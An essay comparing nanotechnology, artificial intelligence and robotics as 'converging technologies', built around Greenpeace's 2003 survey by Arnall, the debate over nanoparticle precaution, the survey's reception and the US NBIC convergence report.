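# Nanotechnology, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Compared as Converging Technologies

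## The three technologies and how they came to be grouped

Governments, campaign groups and scholars have often grouped nanotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics together since about 2000. Nanotechnology deals with matter at the scale of molecules, AI with software for tasks that seem to need human intelligence, and robotics with machines that move and act in the physical world. The fields have separate histories, but they were grouped because of claims about their future, chiefly that progress in one would speed up the others and that their combined effects would be large enough to call for early action by the public or the state. "Converging technologies" became a common name for such groups.

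*Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall, 2003), a survey that Greenpeace commissioned from Imperial College London, was an early attempt to consider the three technologies together. It describes the research, funders, uses and risks of each field. Arnall had trouble with definitions almost immediately because none of the three fields has agreed boundaries.

### Nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Nanotechnology usually means making, measuring or using structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, a scale at which materials behave differently. Much of the difference comes from surfaces, where chemical reactions happen. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/*d* per unit of volume, so a gram of powder in 10-nanometre grains has 100,000 times the surface area of a gram of the same material in 1-millimetre grains. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About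 Nanotechnology*, a page from the US federal research programme, also lists changes in strength, colour, magnetism and conductivity.

No physical change happens at exactly 100 nanometres, the upper size limit in the European Union's legal definition of a nanomaterial. The EU's scientific advisers reported that the limit rested on general consensus, with "no scientific evidence to support the appropriateness of this value", but the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) kept it. The Commission also had to decide what share of a powder's particles must be that small. The advisers' statistical approach gave a threshold of 0.15 per cent, which would have included a great many ordinary materials, and the Commission chose 50 per cent. Whether a powder counted as a nanomaterial could therefore depend on an administrative choice.

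Whether computer chips count as nanotechnology depends on the definition. Their working parts are nanoscale, but a regulator needs a test that a laboratory can run on a powder, and the EU's definition covers only materials made of particles. EUbusiness explains that chips fall outside this definition but within the wider terminology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) confirmed that large solid products do not qualify merely because they have nanoscale structure inside. The US National Science Foundation, which as a funding agency has every reason to count widely, includes faster chips among the achievements of nanotechnology, along with tennis rackets and mRNA vaccines.

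Engineers make nanoscale structures in two ways. In top-down fabrication, they machine or etch a larger piece of material into shape, as chipmakers do with silicon. In bottom-up fabrication, they build a structure from atoms or molecules. Arnall judged that the nanotechnology in use in 2003 was still mainly top-down.

Molecular nanotechnology, the most ambitious form of the bottom-up approach, is the proposed use of tiny machines to build products atom by atom or molecule by molecule. Its central machine, the hypothetical assembler, would place reactive molecules exactly where a design calls for them. A general assembler could build almost anything, including copies of itself. According to Arnall, engineers would first have to find stable, easily handled molecular building blocks, work out how to join them into complex structures to a plan, and then check designs with enormous numbers of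 parts for defects and chemical stability. He reported that a general assembler was probably more than 25 years off, and that the chemist Richard Smalley thought the whole idea fundamentally flawed.

Arnall also treated "bottom-up" and "molecular nanotechnology" as near synonyms, which is confusing because chemists already make bottom-up structures without an assembler, by letting molecules assemble themselves. The American definition has shifted on this point. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) gave the official wording of the time, which included the "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation". The current wording mentions only understanding and controlling matter at 1 to 100 nanometres, where "unique phenomena enable novel applications". *A better nanotechnology definition*, from the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, complained that the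 government had given up. Readers in 2003 therefore had to work out whether a forecast about "nanotechnology" meant a stiffer tennis racket or a self-copying machine.

### Artificial intelligence

Arnall defined AI as the part of computer science that tries to build systems with the characteristics people associate with human intelligence. He divided it by ambition. Strong AI, in his usage, means software that solves problems and achieves goals in the world as well as people do. Weak AI means practical software that models some human abilities, such as recognising speech or spotting a stolen credit card from unusual purchases. (The philosopher John Searle had used the same two terms in 1980 for something else. His "strong AI" was the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.)

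What counts as AI has changed over time. Arnall described an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a technique as intelligent once it works, and many companies whose products relied on AI methods did not use the term. The techniques under the label have changed too. Today "AI" refers mainly to neural networks, which learn from examples. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh found that the major textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s left out neural networks and dealt entirely with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules.

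By 2003 AI's funders had been through two rounds of enthusiasm. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years, and during that decade the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously. Results fell well short. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess it, and his *Lighthill Report* (1973) concluded that no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He singled out the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows so fast with the size of its knowledge that faster computers help little. The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First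 AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that the main American computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, contrary to popular histories and Arnall, which extend the slump to the United States. Funders again spent heavily in the early 1980s, this time on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments, which started their own programmes, among them Alvey in Britain and, from 1983, the Strategic Computing Initiative in the United States. Companies then discovered that they had to hire new experts to maintain their expert systems, the Pentagon dropped its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and a slump of about two decades began. Arnall, writing in the middle of it, noted a smaller revival in the 1990s around software agents, programs that act on a user's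 behalf.

Lighthill doubted that AI was a single field. He divided the research into advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular jobs, and computer-based study of the brain and nervous system. Both had clear aims, but he thought automation had more in common with control engineering, and the study of the brain with biology, than the two had with each other. In his view, only a bridge between them could make AI a single subject. That bridge was building robots, the area where he found progress most discouraging.

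### Robotics

Thirty years later, Arnall instead made robotics a subsection of AI. He started with the definition of robotics as "the science of extending human motor capabilities with machines", then showed that it fits ordinary usage poorly. A cruise missile uses many of the navigation and control techniques developed for mobile robots, yet hardly anyone calls it a robot. Some researchers did call "softbots" robots, although these programs have no body and operate only inside information systems. Arnall settled on defining robotics as the attempt to give intelligent software some power of movement.

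That choice suits a Mars rover better than a factory arm. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began operating at a General Motors plant in 1961. Moravec (2003) describes it as repeating sequences of motions, and it needed no AI to do so.

ISO (2021) now defines a robot as a programmed, actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. This definition excludes softbots but, read literally, includes cruise missiles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would welcome the exclusion of softbots, since he complains that headline writers have hijacked the word "robot" for mindless software. But a written standard does not settle how people use the word. At a roundtable reported by Robohub, one participant concluded that no general definition could hold across fields and stages of technology. Something close to the AI effect also came up in the discussion: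 once a robot does its job well, people start calling it a vacuum cleaner or a car instead.

### What "emerging" means

Arnall called all three fields "emerging technologies", a phrase in wide use with no agreed meaning. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found 2,201 publications with the phrase or a variant in the title and worked down to a core of twelve that helped to define it. They drew out five attributes:

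- **Radical novelty.** The technology does its job on a different basic principle from its predecessors, as an electric car does beside a petrol one.
- **Relatively fast growth.** Researchers, funding, publications or products multiply faster than in comparable technologies.
- **Coherence.** A community of experts has formed around the technology, which has separated to some degree from its parent fields and stays separate for a time.
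- **Prominent impact.** The technology could change a whole economy, or just one domain, such as the diagnosis of a single disease.
- **Uncertainty and ambiguity.** Most of the impact lies ahead. Nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, and social groups disagree about what the technology is for.

Nine of the twelve core works mentioned impact and only two mentioned novelty, so earlier writers mostly used "emerging" to mean "likely to matter". Rotolo and colleagues also treat emergence as a temporary phase. A technology starts out very novel, with little growth or coherence. As a community forms and growth speeds up, the novelty declines and the outcomes become easier to foresee.

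The three fields stood at different points on this scheme in 2003. Nanotechnology was growing quickly, and Arnall cited a count in which its scientific papers increased by 27 per cent a year between 1989 and 1998. It was weakest on coherence, and Rotolo and colleagues give it as an example of a general label for technologies that analysts might do better to treat separately. AI was about fifty years old, and robotics had been in factories for forty. Either could still qualify, because an old technology can be radically novel in a new setting. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and was novel again in telegraphy, broadcasting and Wi-Fi. AI's new settings in 2003 included fraud detection and the mining of commercial data.

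The terms "disruptive", "enabling" and "converging" are often used alongside "emerging", but they mean different things. A disruptive technology displaces older products, and firms that fail to adapt decline with them. An enabling technology is a general capability with uses in many industries. Electricity, the standard example, is no longer emerging, while a new test for one disease may be emerging without enabling much else. "Converging" describes a relation between fields, so it cannot apply to a single technology by itself.

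### Three senses of convergence

The word covers at least three relations, and people who argue about convergence often have different ones in mind.

One field may supply tools to another. Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, gave two examples in his foreword to Arnall's survey: nanotechnology could boost AI by increasing computing power, and a general assembler would require advances in AI and robotics. Nanotechnology products were already reaching the chip industry in 2003, but no general assembler existed. Supplying tools also doesn't necessarily bring two fields closer together. Astronomy, for example, has depended on computers for decades and is still separate from computer science.

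Fields may merge, so that the same people work on problems that don't belong to either discipline alone. Arnall saw the boundary between the physical and life sciences blurring in this way. Parr thought nanotechnology might well merge with biotechnology first, because it was using the tools and structures of living things to make tiny machines.

A government may also fund several fields under one heading. Parr called nanotechnology "a convenient label for a variety of scientific disciplines" and a way to get money from government budgets. Sociologists call such a label an umbrella term. A label can also discourage funding. The planners of Britain's Alvey programme wrote about "knowledge based systems" so that nobody would connect it with the AI that Lighthill had condemned.

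The evidence for each relation is different. Products show whether one field supplies tools to another, and co-authorship and citations show whether fields are merging. Budgets show common funding, which can begin suddenly, before any scientist has changed what they do. That funding may then draw researchers together, so a label first used to raise money can come to describe a real connection between the fields.

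### How the grouping took shape

The main events fall within two decades:

- **1986:** The American engineer Eric Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, which introduces the assembler to a wide public.
- **2000:** The United States launches the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the world's first national programme of its kind according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. (Arnall misdates the launch to 1997.)
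- **April 2000:** The computer scientist Bill Joy warns in *Wired* magazine that new technologies could make humans an endangered species.
- **December 2001:** A US workshop proposes to advance nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science together, under the abbreviation NBIC.
- **July 2003:** Greenpeace publishes Arnall's survey.
- **2004:** An expert group advising the European Commission publishes its own report on converging technologies.

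The group kept changing. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The NBIC list does not list robotics separately and puts AI under broader headings. When Greenpeace (2002) and *New Scientist* held a public debate on new technologies, they listed nanotechnology, AI, robotics and "new biotechnology". Arnall's survey kept the first three and dropped the last, perhaps because Greenpeace was already campaigning against genetically modified crops and knew the subject. Only nanotechnology appears on every list, and its definition was the least settled.

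## The view that the public should choose early: Greenpeace's 2003 map

A new technology is easiest to change before companies have built factories for it and governments have written it into their economic plans, but few people outside the laboratories know much about it then. In his foreword to Arnall's survey, Doug Parr of Greenpeace called for "thorough public scrutiny before financial or political commitments to new technologies become irreversible". Nobody can foresee every consequence of a technology, and Parr thought it unreasonable to expect everyone to share responsibility for the bad ones if an "elite few" had decided to go ahead. He also thought that a technology's uses depend largely on the interests of whoever owns it.

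### How the survey came about

The survey grew out of four public debates that Greenpeace and *New Scientist* held in April and May 2002. At the third, on new technologies, the speakers disagreed about whether the public had any choice. Robin Grove-White warned of a backlash. According to Greenpeace's summary, he complained that people's legitimate questions about power and responsibility were labelled irrational because they did not fit conventional risk assessment. Ian Pearson, from the telecoms company BT, said that a rising number of technologies could cause human extinction and would be cheap enough for a suicidal teenager to use. The other two speakers doubted that anyone could hold the technologies back. John Turney expected the desire for longer lives to defeat any attempt at control, and the novelist Brian Aldiss thought human curiosity made androids inevitable.

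Greenpeace had trouble finding speakers for these debates because few people could give an overview of the technologies. Finding out what the first products would be, or how they might affect the environment, was even harder, so Greenpeace commissioned a survey.

Arnall split the survey into two halves, one on nanotechnology and one on AI, which included robotics. Each half opens with an introduction, then covers research, applications, "reality and hype" and concerns, and ends with a discussion. Under "reality and hype" he separated likely products from visions such as the assembler. Under "concerns" he tried to separate near-term hazards from long-term ones, which he defined as unlikely to appear within 10 to 15 years. He read documents ranging from industry white papers to pressure group publications and interviewed five specialists.

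Nanotechnology takes up thirty pages of the survey and all fourteen of its tables, while AI and robotics share eighteen pages. Much of the technical account of AI comes from American reviews written between 1994 and 1996, so parts of it were already out of date by 2003.

In his section on hype, Arnall dates the launch of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative to 1997, but his section on public funding has the correct year, 2000. The error matters a little because his funding figures start in 1997, so a reader who took the wrong date would credit the initiative with all the growth since then. US government spending had already more than doubled by 2000, from $116 million in 1997 to $270 million.

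### What the comparison found

These are Arnall's main comparisons:

| | Nanotechnology | AI and robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | About $2.2 billion worldwide in 2002, five times the 1997 total | No overall figure; the US government spent about $1.4 billion on all computer science research in 1998 |
| Industry funding | Expected to match or exceed government funding in 2002 | About two-thirds of computer science funding, according to a NASA research director |
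| Patents | From 28 to 180 at the European Patent Office between 1981 and 1998 | From about 100 to 1,700 US patents mentioning AI between 1989 and 1999 |
| Near-term concerns | Toxic particles, lasting pollution, unequal access, private ownership of molecules | Surveillance, autonomous weapons, unnoticed spread |
| Public standing | New and exciting | Highly specialised and unproven |

The funding figures for nanotechnology and AI aren't comparable. Arnall warned that the nanotechnology totals should be treated with caution because nobody agreed on what to count, and his own tables give Japan's spending for 2002 as both $650 million and $750 million. He found no overview of AI funding, which governments usually put under computer science, and could pick out only fragments, such as a Pentagon programme in intelligent systems and software that received roughly $60 million in 1995. This is a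 problem for anyone who wants the public to choose early, because the nanotechnology label, whatever its faults, gave critics a budget to examine, and they had no equivalent for AI.

AI patents rose from 100 to 1,700 in ten years, or about 33 per cent a year, while Arnall's source gives nanotechnology patents an average growth of 7 per cent a year in the 1990s. The counts come from different offices and use different methods, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits poorly with the view that nanotechnology was advancing rapidly while AI struggled. AI was spreading inside larger products, where the public did not notice it and funding statistics did not include it.

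The survey cites an estimate that less than $500,000 of the US programme's proposed $710 million budget for 2003 was for studying environmental impact, or about 7 cents in every $100. The estimate came from Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre for environmental nanotechnology at Rice University. Arnall's breakdown of the same budget gives the Environmental Protection Agency $5 million, so if both figures are right, most of even that agency's share went to other work. Colvin's explanation was that a scientist gains more from showing that a nanomaterial can cure a disease than from showing that it may cause one.

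Most nanoparticles on the market were smaller versions of familiar materials, and manufacturers had tested only the larger versions. Colvin suggested that the large surface of nanomaterials could pick up contaminants such as cadmium and carry them long distances through groundwater. Particles that slip past the immune system would be useful for delivering drugs but worrying if they carried something harmful. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny, very strong cylinders of carbon, are long and durable like asbestos fibres. A NASA study found that breathing in large quantities of them could damage the lungs. Arnall noted that nanotubes are essentially similar to soot, so the damage was not particularly surprising, and he wanted far more experiments before anyone drew a conclusion.

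Arnall's concerns about AI were mainly ethical. The US Department of Defense was developing systems to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism, which posed risks to privacy. It also hoped to field unmanned combat aircraft by 2008, and a missile defence system would have to decide within seconds whether to destroy an incoming object. Critics pointed out that nobody could test a missile defence system realistically except in combat. Arnall thought the fear of a robot takeover was poorly founded. He worried more that AI would enter people's lives unnoticed because companies embedded it in other software.

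This difference affects what early public involvement can achieve. Researchers can test whether a particle damages lungs, and most people would agree on what to do if it does, but no experiment can settle how much surveillance is acceptable.

### Does progress hinge on public approval?

Arnall wrote that his survey could reach no decisive conclusions, but its last pages argue from the contrasting fortunes of nanotechnology and AI that technological progress is not automatic and that much of it "hinges on public approval". The public saw nanotechnology as new and exciting, which helped it to grow, whereas AI had disappointed people in the 1960s and 1980s and struggled for funds. Yet both fields relabelled themselves to win money. AI researchers had repeatedly "rediscovered" their field to survive, and "nano" was a useful tag for work that extended the micromechanical engineering of the 1960s.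 The two fields could also supply each other with tools, as Parr's foreword noted.

Arnall's own evidence mostly points to other causes. AI lost its British funding after the Lighthill Report, a verdict by one expert for other experts that would have done the same damage if the public had loved AI. Nanotechnology's money came largely from governments that were afraid of falling behind one another. Arnall reported that most of the recent growth in interest came from governments, investors, large companies and scientists, and the ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) complained that the technology was still little known outside scientific and business circles. Public enthusiasm can hardly explain a fivefold rise in spending on something most people had never heard of.

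There is some evidence for Arnall's premise. He cites a 1999 study by the US National Research Council in which research managers were sure that controversy over AI had affected its funding and the aims of many programmes. Funders may well avoid a field they expect to be controversial, even if the public has no direct say. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) also described growing worry among researchers that the public would reject nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified (GM) crops.

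But approval matters much less when the customer is an army. Arnall found little evidence that a public debate about AI would affect military or commercial interests, and Parr wrote that many AI applications belonged to agencies that "do not readily respond to public concern". People also can't easily reject something they don't notice. Nine of the ten leading US credit card companies used a neural network called Falcon to look for fraud, and cardholders had no occasion to approve or disapprove of it.

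The premise holds best for things that people can recognise and refuse, such as food or sunscreen, and is weakest for weapons, surveillance and hidden software. If developers always needed public approval, they would consult people early out of self-interest. Since they often don't need it, the public needs a formal way to be heard, which is a stronger argument for Greenpeace's proposals than the one in Arnall's conclusion.

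### The social constitution and the citizens' jury

Those proposals are Parr's, and they appear in the foreword. Parr wanted to know why Europeans had resisted GM crops but happily bought mobile phones. His answer was that the two technologies had a different "social constitution", by which he meant the answers to a set of questions:

- Who is in control?
- Where can people get information that they trust?
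- On what terms is the technology being introduced?
- What are the risks, how certain are they, and who bears them?
- Who gets the benefits, and are they the same people who bear the risks?
- Who takes responsibility if something goes wrong?

The idea seems to come partly from Grove-White, who spoke at the 2002 debate. The survey's first endnote cites *Wising Up*, a study of the public and new technologies that he wrote with two colleagues at Lancaster University in 2000.

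Phone masts are Parr's best example. People liked mobile phones but objected to the masts, although the phones do not work without them. A phone's owner gets the benefit and accepts whatever risk comes with it, while people who live next to a mast may feel they bear a risk for everyone else's convenience. An assessment of the physical hazard alone would leave out this difference.

The questions are less useful for prediction. Parr gives no way of weighing one against another, and some of them don't separate his two cases. Large companies controlled mobile networks as well as GM seeds, so control alone cannot explain why people accepted one and not the other. The obvious benefit of mobile phones to the buyer probably mattered more. Parr's forecast of a "rocky ride" for some aspects of nanotechnology was a reasonable guess, based on their social constitution being closer to that of GM crops.

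To give people a say, Parr suggested a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence and then make recommendations. The jury would examine nanotechnology research in agriculture, defence, energy, medicine and information technology, and suggest which areas should have priority. It would also consider the speculative work that any research programme needs. Britain's research councils, the public bodies that pay for much university science, could commit to considering the results, though they would not have to follow them. Parr insisted on at least this commitment because he feared that a public dialogue would otherwise be only a sophisticated way of "engineering user-acceptance". He also suspected that it might already be late, since nanotechnology had so much money and momentum behind it.

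Parr saw no need for a jury on toxicity. He thought a debate about society was "a bit of a luxury" while manufacturers were selling new materials without basic safety data. The European Union was then planning a "no data, no market" rule for synthetic chemicals. He wanted a similar approach to new nanomaterials, treating them as hazardous until someone showed otherwise.

### How far should precaution go?

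The ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada, went further and called for a worldwide moratorium on the manufacture of nanomaterials until scientists better understood how they interact with living things. GMWatch carried the group's announcement of its own report, *The Big Down*, an 80-page study of technologies converging at the nanoscale, due in January 2003. In June that year, the ETC Group and Greenpeace were among the hosts of a seminar on nanotechnology at the European Parliament.

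The ETC Group accused scientists and governments of having already mishandled nanoparticles. After a quarter of a century of laboratory work, there was still no common procedure for protecting the people who handled them. Governments had also let the particles into consumer products without new tests because larger grains of the same substance had already been approved. The group thought the industry was using the far-fetched idea of runaway mechanical robots to make all its critics look foolish. The group's own long-term fear was about biology. Researchers at Stony Brook in New York had assembled a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and others were programming bacteria to signal to one another. The group argued that engineers had little reason to build self-copying machines from scratch when living cells could already copy themselves.

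As a remedy, the ETC Group wanted governments to negotiate a legally binding International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies, so that each new technology would not need its own campaign. This is also a form of early choice, but states would make it, whereas Parr would have started with a group of citizens and a research budget.

Arnall accepted that the ETC Group's demand for a moratorium made sense to anyone who held a precautionary view, but he raised objections to it. Nanotechnology covers so many materials and disciplines that it would be hard to say what a ban applied to, and a ban might drive research underground, where nobody could supervise it. He concluded that an externally imposed moratorium on nanotechnology seemed "both unpractical and probably damaging at present". He described a lighter alternative, in which governments would monitor sales and scientists would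 largely regulate themselves, as they had done with early DNA research. But he warned the industry that it might bring a moratorium on itself if it ignored public concerns, and he wanted it to pay for far more safety research.

The foreword and the main text are consistent, because Arnall opposed a ban on a whole field, while Parr wanted to shift the burden of proof for particular materials. In October 2003, Greenpeace UK's *Nanotechnology* (2003) went further than both by calling for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that this was safe. It took no position on the field as a whole, because the applications were too diverse. The proposed moratorium was narrower than the ETC Group's demand. It would not affect computer chips, for example, but it would also do little for a factory worker who breathed in particles that never left the building.

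Greenpeace had some difficulty explaining this distinction. The Foresight Institute's *Greenpeace UK position on nanotech* points to a letter that Parr sent to *The Times* after a critic described Greenpeace as opposed to nanotechnology. The moratorium also met practical objections. At a meeting reported by Chemistry World, the Swiss nanotechnology researcher Harry Heinzelmann said that nobody can prove that a risk doesn't exist, and that campaigners used this as a loophole. He asked Parr how the possible environmental harm from titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen compared with sunscreen's protection against skin cancer.

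Both points are fair, but neither defeats Greenpeace's demand. Regulators approve medicines without proof that they carry no risk. They decide in advance which tests a product must pass, and Greenpeace's demand would have been easier to defend if it had named such tests. The sunscreen question is harder, because delay can also lead to deaths.

### The reception

The industry's first response was furious. Mark Modzelewski, head of the American trade group NanoBusiness Alliance, called the survey "industrial terrorism", according to Small Times' *Greenpeace Wades Into Nano Debate With Report That Calls For Caution* (2003). He thought Greenpeace wanted to raise funds and gain a hold over a new industry by frightening people. This was an odd reaction to a survey that rejected a general moratorium and mainly recommended more research.

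Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the nanotechnology business, thought the attack was a blunder. In *Nanotechnology industry takes Greenpeace's bait* (2003), he pointed out that Parr had described the industry as gaining so much momentum that public debate might not be able to influence it. Modzelewski seemed to have confirmed this "right on cue". *Just Say Nano*, in the magazine Reason, found some merit in Lovy's point and added that people didn't have to be "a raving green" to worry about nanotechnology in the wrong hands.

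Lovy set out his own criticisms over several days on the blog that carried *Don't hate me because I'm nano-beautiful* (2003). He thought Greenpeace was refighting its battle over GM food in a place where conditions were different. Parr never said who the "elite few" were, and Lovy thought consumers were in control because they decided what to buy. In his view, stain-resistant trousers and sunscreen had succeeded because people wanted them. He described nanotechnology as a tool, and thought the public should discuss what kind of society to build with it instead of whether it was good or bad.

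Lovy may not have realised how well Arnall's text supported him on the market. Parr's foreword described the new materials and processes as "technology-pushed rather than market-led". Arnall says this about basic research, but describes much of the work on near-term applications as "market-pulled". Parr left out the second point, which did not suit his argument.

Lovy's faith in consumers is less convincing. Shoppers can choose only if they know what they are buying, and he himself noted that L'Oréal had used nanomaterials in its products since 1995, years before the press took much notice. Shoppers also had no say over the government money that paid for most of the early research.

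Lovy also objected that Greenpeace had invoked precaution too early. Scientists knew so little about how nanoparticles behave in the body, he wrote, that they could not "even have a doubt". He wanted them to study specific materials first and raise the alarm later if they found a problem. He agreed with Greenpeace that the research was lacking, and promised to join its protest if companies kept selling a harmful material without telling people. But hardly anyone was funding the research his plan depended on, and the products were already in shops.

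The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group concerned mainly with molecular nanotechnology, was friendlier. In *CRN Offers Qualified Endorsement of Greenpeace Nanotech Report* (2003), it called the survey a step forward and supported the citizens' jury. It disagreed with Parr about motives. He had written that technology is potentially disastrous in the hands of people who care little about its effects. The Center replied that companies work best when they pursue profit and scientists when they pursue knowledge, so campaigners and governments should supply at least some of the concern for health and the environment. It also noted that people routinely use hazardous materials safely, so calling a nanomaterial hazardous does not settle whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

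The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology welcomed the survey partly because Arnall had called molecular nanotechnology difficult without ruling it out, while many scientists dismissed it as impossible. The Center suggested that the jury might consider whether to ask for a full feasibility study. Five weeks later it had a ten-page supplement ready on the subject, which Eric Drexler, one of its advisers, praised in KurzweilAI's *CRN Comments on Greenpeace Nanotech Report* (2003).

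### The argument after 2003

Experts soon gave some support to the concern about particles. In March 2004 the European Commission invited seventeen experts, including Arnall, to a workshop in Brussels on risks over the next three to five years. The European Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004) reports their unanimous conclusion that nobody could predict the harmful effects of nanoparticles from the known toxicity of the same material in bulk. This matched the ETC Group's complaint about untested ingredients and weakened the case for relying on old approvals.

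The experts also separated free nanoparticles, which can enter the body and move around in it, from particles fixed inside another material, which are much less likely to cause concern. Regulators could therefore be stricter about a loose powder than about a tennis racket containing fixed particles. The panel made twelve recommendations, including better tests, a review of existing regulations, a dialogue with the public, and containment of free engineered particles, but it did not recommend a moratorium.

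Arnall and Parr had written a short paper for that meeting, and they published the full version, *Moving the nanoscience and technology (NST) debate forwards*, the following year (Arnall and Parr, 2005). They argued that two extreme visions of the distant future, one utopian and one catastrophic, had taken over the public debate. Since nobody could know which was nearer the truth, they wanted people to concentrate on present issues. They also made the social constitution central to their case, calling it crucial to any meaningful discussion of costs and benefits. In 2003 the phrase had appeared only in Parr's foreword, so on this point Arnall had moved closer to his client's view.

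The joint paper was about nanotechnology. Its title and abstract do not mention AI or robotics, although Arnall had written two years earlier that 2003 was the right time to begin a public debate about AI.

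## The view that governments should advance the fields together

While Parr worried that public debate might come too late, American science officials wanted governments to speed up the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind. They thought these fields could achieve far more together than apart.

### The NBIC report

Their main statement is the report of a workshop held on 3 and 4 December 2001. According to HUM-MOLGEN's *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a notice on a genetics website, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research, organised the workshop with the Department of Commerce. The government subcommittee that coordinates the National Nanotechnology Initiative had requested it. Mihail Roco, an NSF official who chaired that subcommittee, edited the report with his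 NSF colleague William Sims Bainbridge. The idea of uniting the four fields therefore came from people in charge of nanotechnology, which may explain why the argument starts at the nanoscale.

In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, Roco and Bainbridge collected contributions from a very mixed group, including the politician Newt Gingrich, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the robotics engineer James Albus. The report listed twenty benefits that the participants thought possible within 20 years, given the right investments. One was a fast, direct link between the human brain and machines, which would change factory work, driving and warfare. Another was robots and software agents made more useful by working on principles compatible with human goals and personality. The press preferred the more distant visions. Frauenheim (2002) opened a CNET story, *When brains meet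 computer brawn*, by suggesting that within this century people might link their brains into a global collective intelligence, live well beyond 100 and upload parts of their personalities to a network.

In a follow-up volume, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, Bainbridge and Roco (2005) treat AI as part of cognitive science, along with psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience. They also describe it as part of computer science, so it connects the "cogno" and the "info" in their scheme. Robotics has no fixed place and appears mainly among the applications. The uses of AI in the volume include a personal adviser and a system for preserving a person's information over a lifetime. Both are aids to people. Because the scheme treats AI as a way to improve human thinking, it has no obvious place for Arnall's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

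### The case and its weak points

Bainbridge and Roco base the integration of technology on the "unity of nature at the nanoscale", where very different things have parts of similar size. A DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide, some transistors in 2005 were 50 nanometres wide, and the vesicles that store a nerve cell's chemical signals are also nanoscale. Someone who can control matter at this scale should therefore be able to contribute to medicine, computing and the study of the brain.

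Similar size is a weak kind of unity, though. All these things also consist of atoms, but that doesn't make expertise in chip design useful in brain surgery. A nerve cell's contribution to thought depends on its connections to many other cells, which a close study of its vesicles would not reveal. Bainbridge and Roco offer a partial answer, since they expect integration to also need a common information system and new simulations that can follow behaviour from the nanoscale up to larger systems. This is reasonable, but it relies on computing for much of the unification.

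If the fields deal with similar matter, they can use similar tools. Nanotechnologists and biotechnologists both handle complex molecules, so a technique from one field often works in the other, and both depend on better sensors and computers. This is the best-supported part of the case. Shared tools need not bring fields together, as the example of astronomy showed, but public funding can be justified without a merger if the tools are too expensive for each discipline to buy separately, as many nanotechnology tools are. American agencies run networks of shared laboratories where researchers from many fields can make and examine tiny structures.

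Proponents also claim that combined fields yield more than separate ones. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) gives the example of the electric car, which became practical once batteries, lightweight materials, sensors and computing power had advanced far enough to work together. Similarly, to treat the brain, doctors need both a theory of how it works and probes that they can implant without damaging the tissue.

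Bainbridge and Roco claim much more than this. They dismiss biochemistry, astrophysics and social psychology as "small-scale convergence" and predict a "major phase change in the nature of science and technology". Yet biochemistry transformed medicine without a programme to unite all the sciences, and it is hard to say what observation would distinguish a phase change from many more mergers of the same kind. Examples such as the electric car also leave out the combinations that failed. Collaboration is difficult too. One chapter of the 2005 volume describes the social and cultural difficulties that computer scientists and earthquake engineers had when they tried to build a shared online laboratory. A supporter can reply that these difficulties are why collaboration should be funded and studied. That is a good argument for modest experiments, but it gives little support to the prediction of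 a phase change.

Bainbridge and Roco concluded that governments should fund research across disciplines. Yet they believed that the fields were already merging "at an accelerating rate", which would seem to make government help unnecessary. Their case for funding rested on the timing and direction of the merger. The question at the first conference was whether NBIC projects would have any impact, and at the later ones it was how and when, so that society could benefit "better, sooner and in a responsible way". Bainbridge and Roco also found it hard to see how, without convergence, humanity could avoid conflicts over limited resources like those of the twentieth century.

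Governments also have less influence over the timing than they once did. Stanford University notes that federal support for AI research amounts to billions of dollars, while private companies talk of sums a hundred or more times larger. Companies can combine fields themselves when they expect a product to result. The case for government support is therefore strongest for long-term research, training and shared equipment, and weaker for work that is close to market.

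European critics soon objected to making human enhancement the goal. In the United States, nanotechnology already had a national programme, but the NBIC proposal at first produced mainly conferences and books, with meetings in Los Angeles, New York and Hawaii between 2003 and 2005.

### How the nanotechnology initiative works

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) describes the initiative as a partnership of 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions. Each agency decides how much to spend on nanotechnology in consultation with the White House and Congress. The initiative's budget is the sum of these amounts, not a central fund. The interagency subcommittee behind the NBIC workshop coordinates the work with the support of a small office. A 2003 law gives the programme its legal basis and requires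 an annual report.

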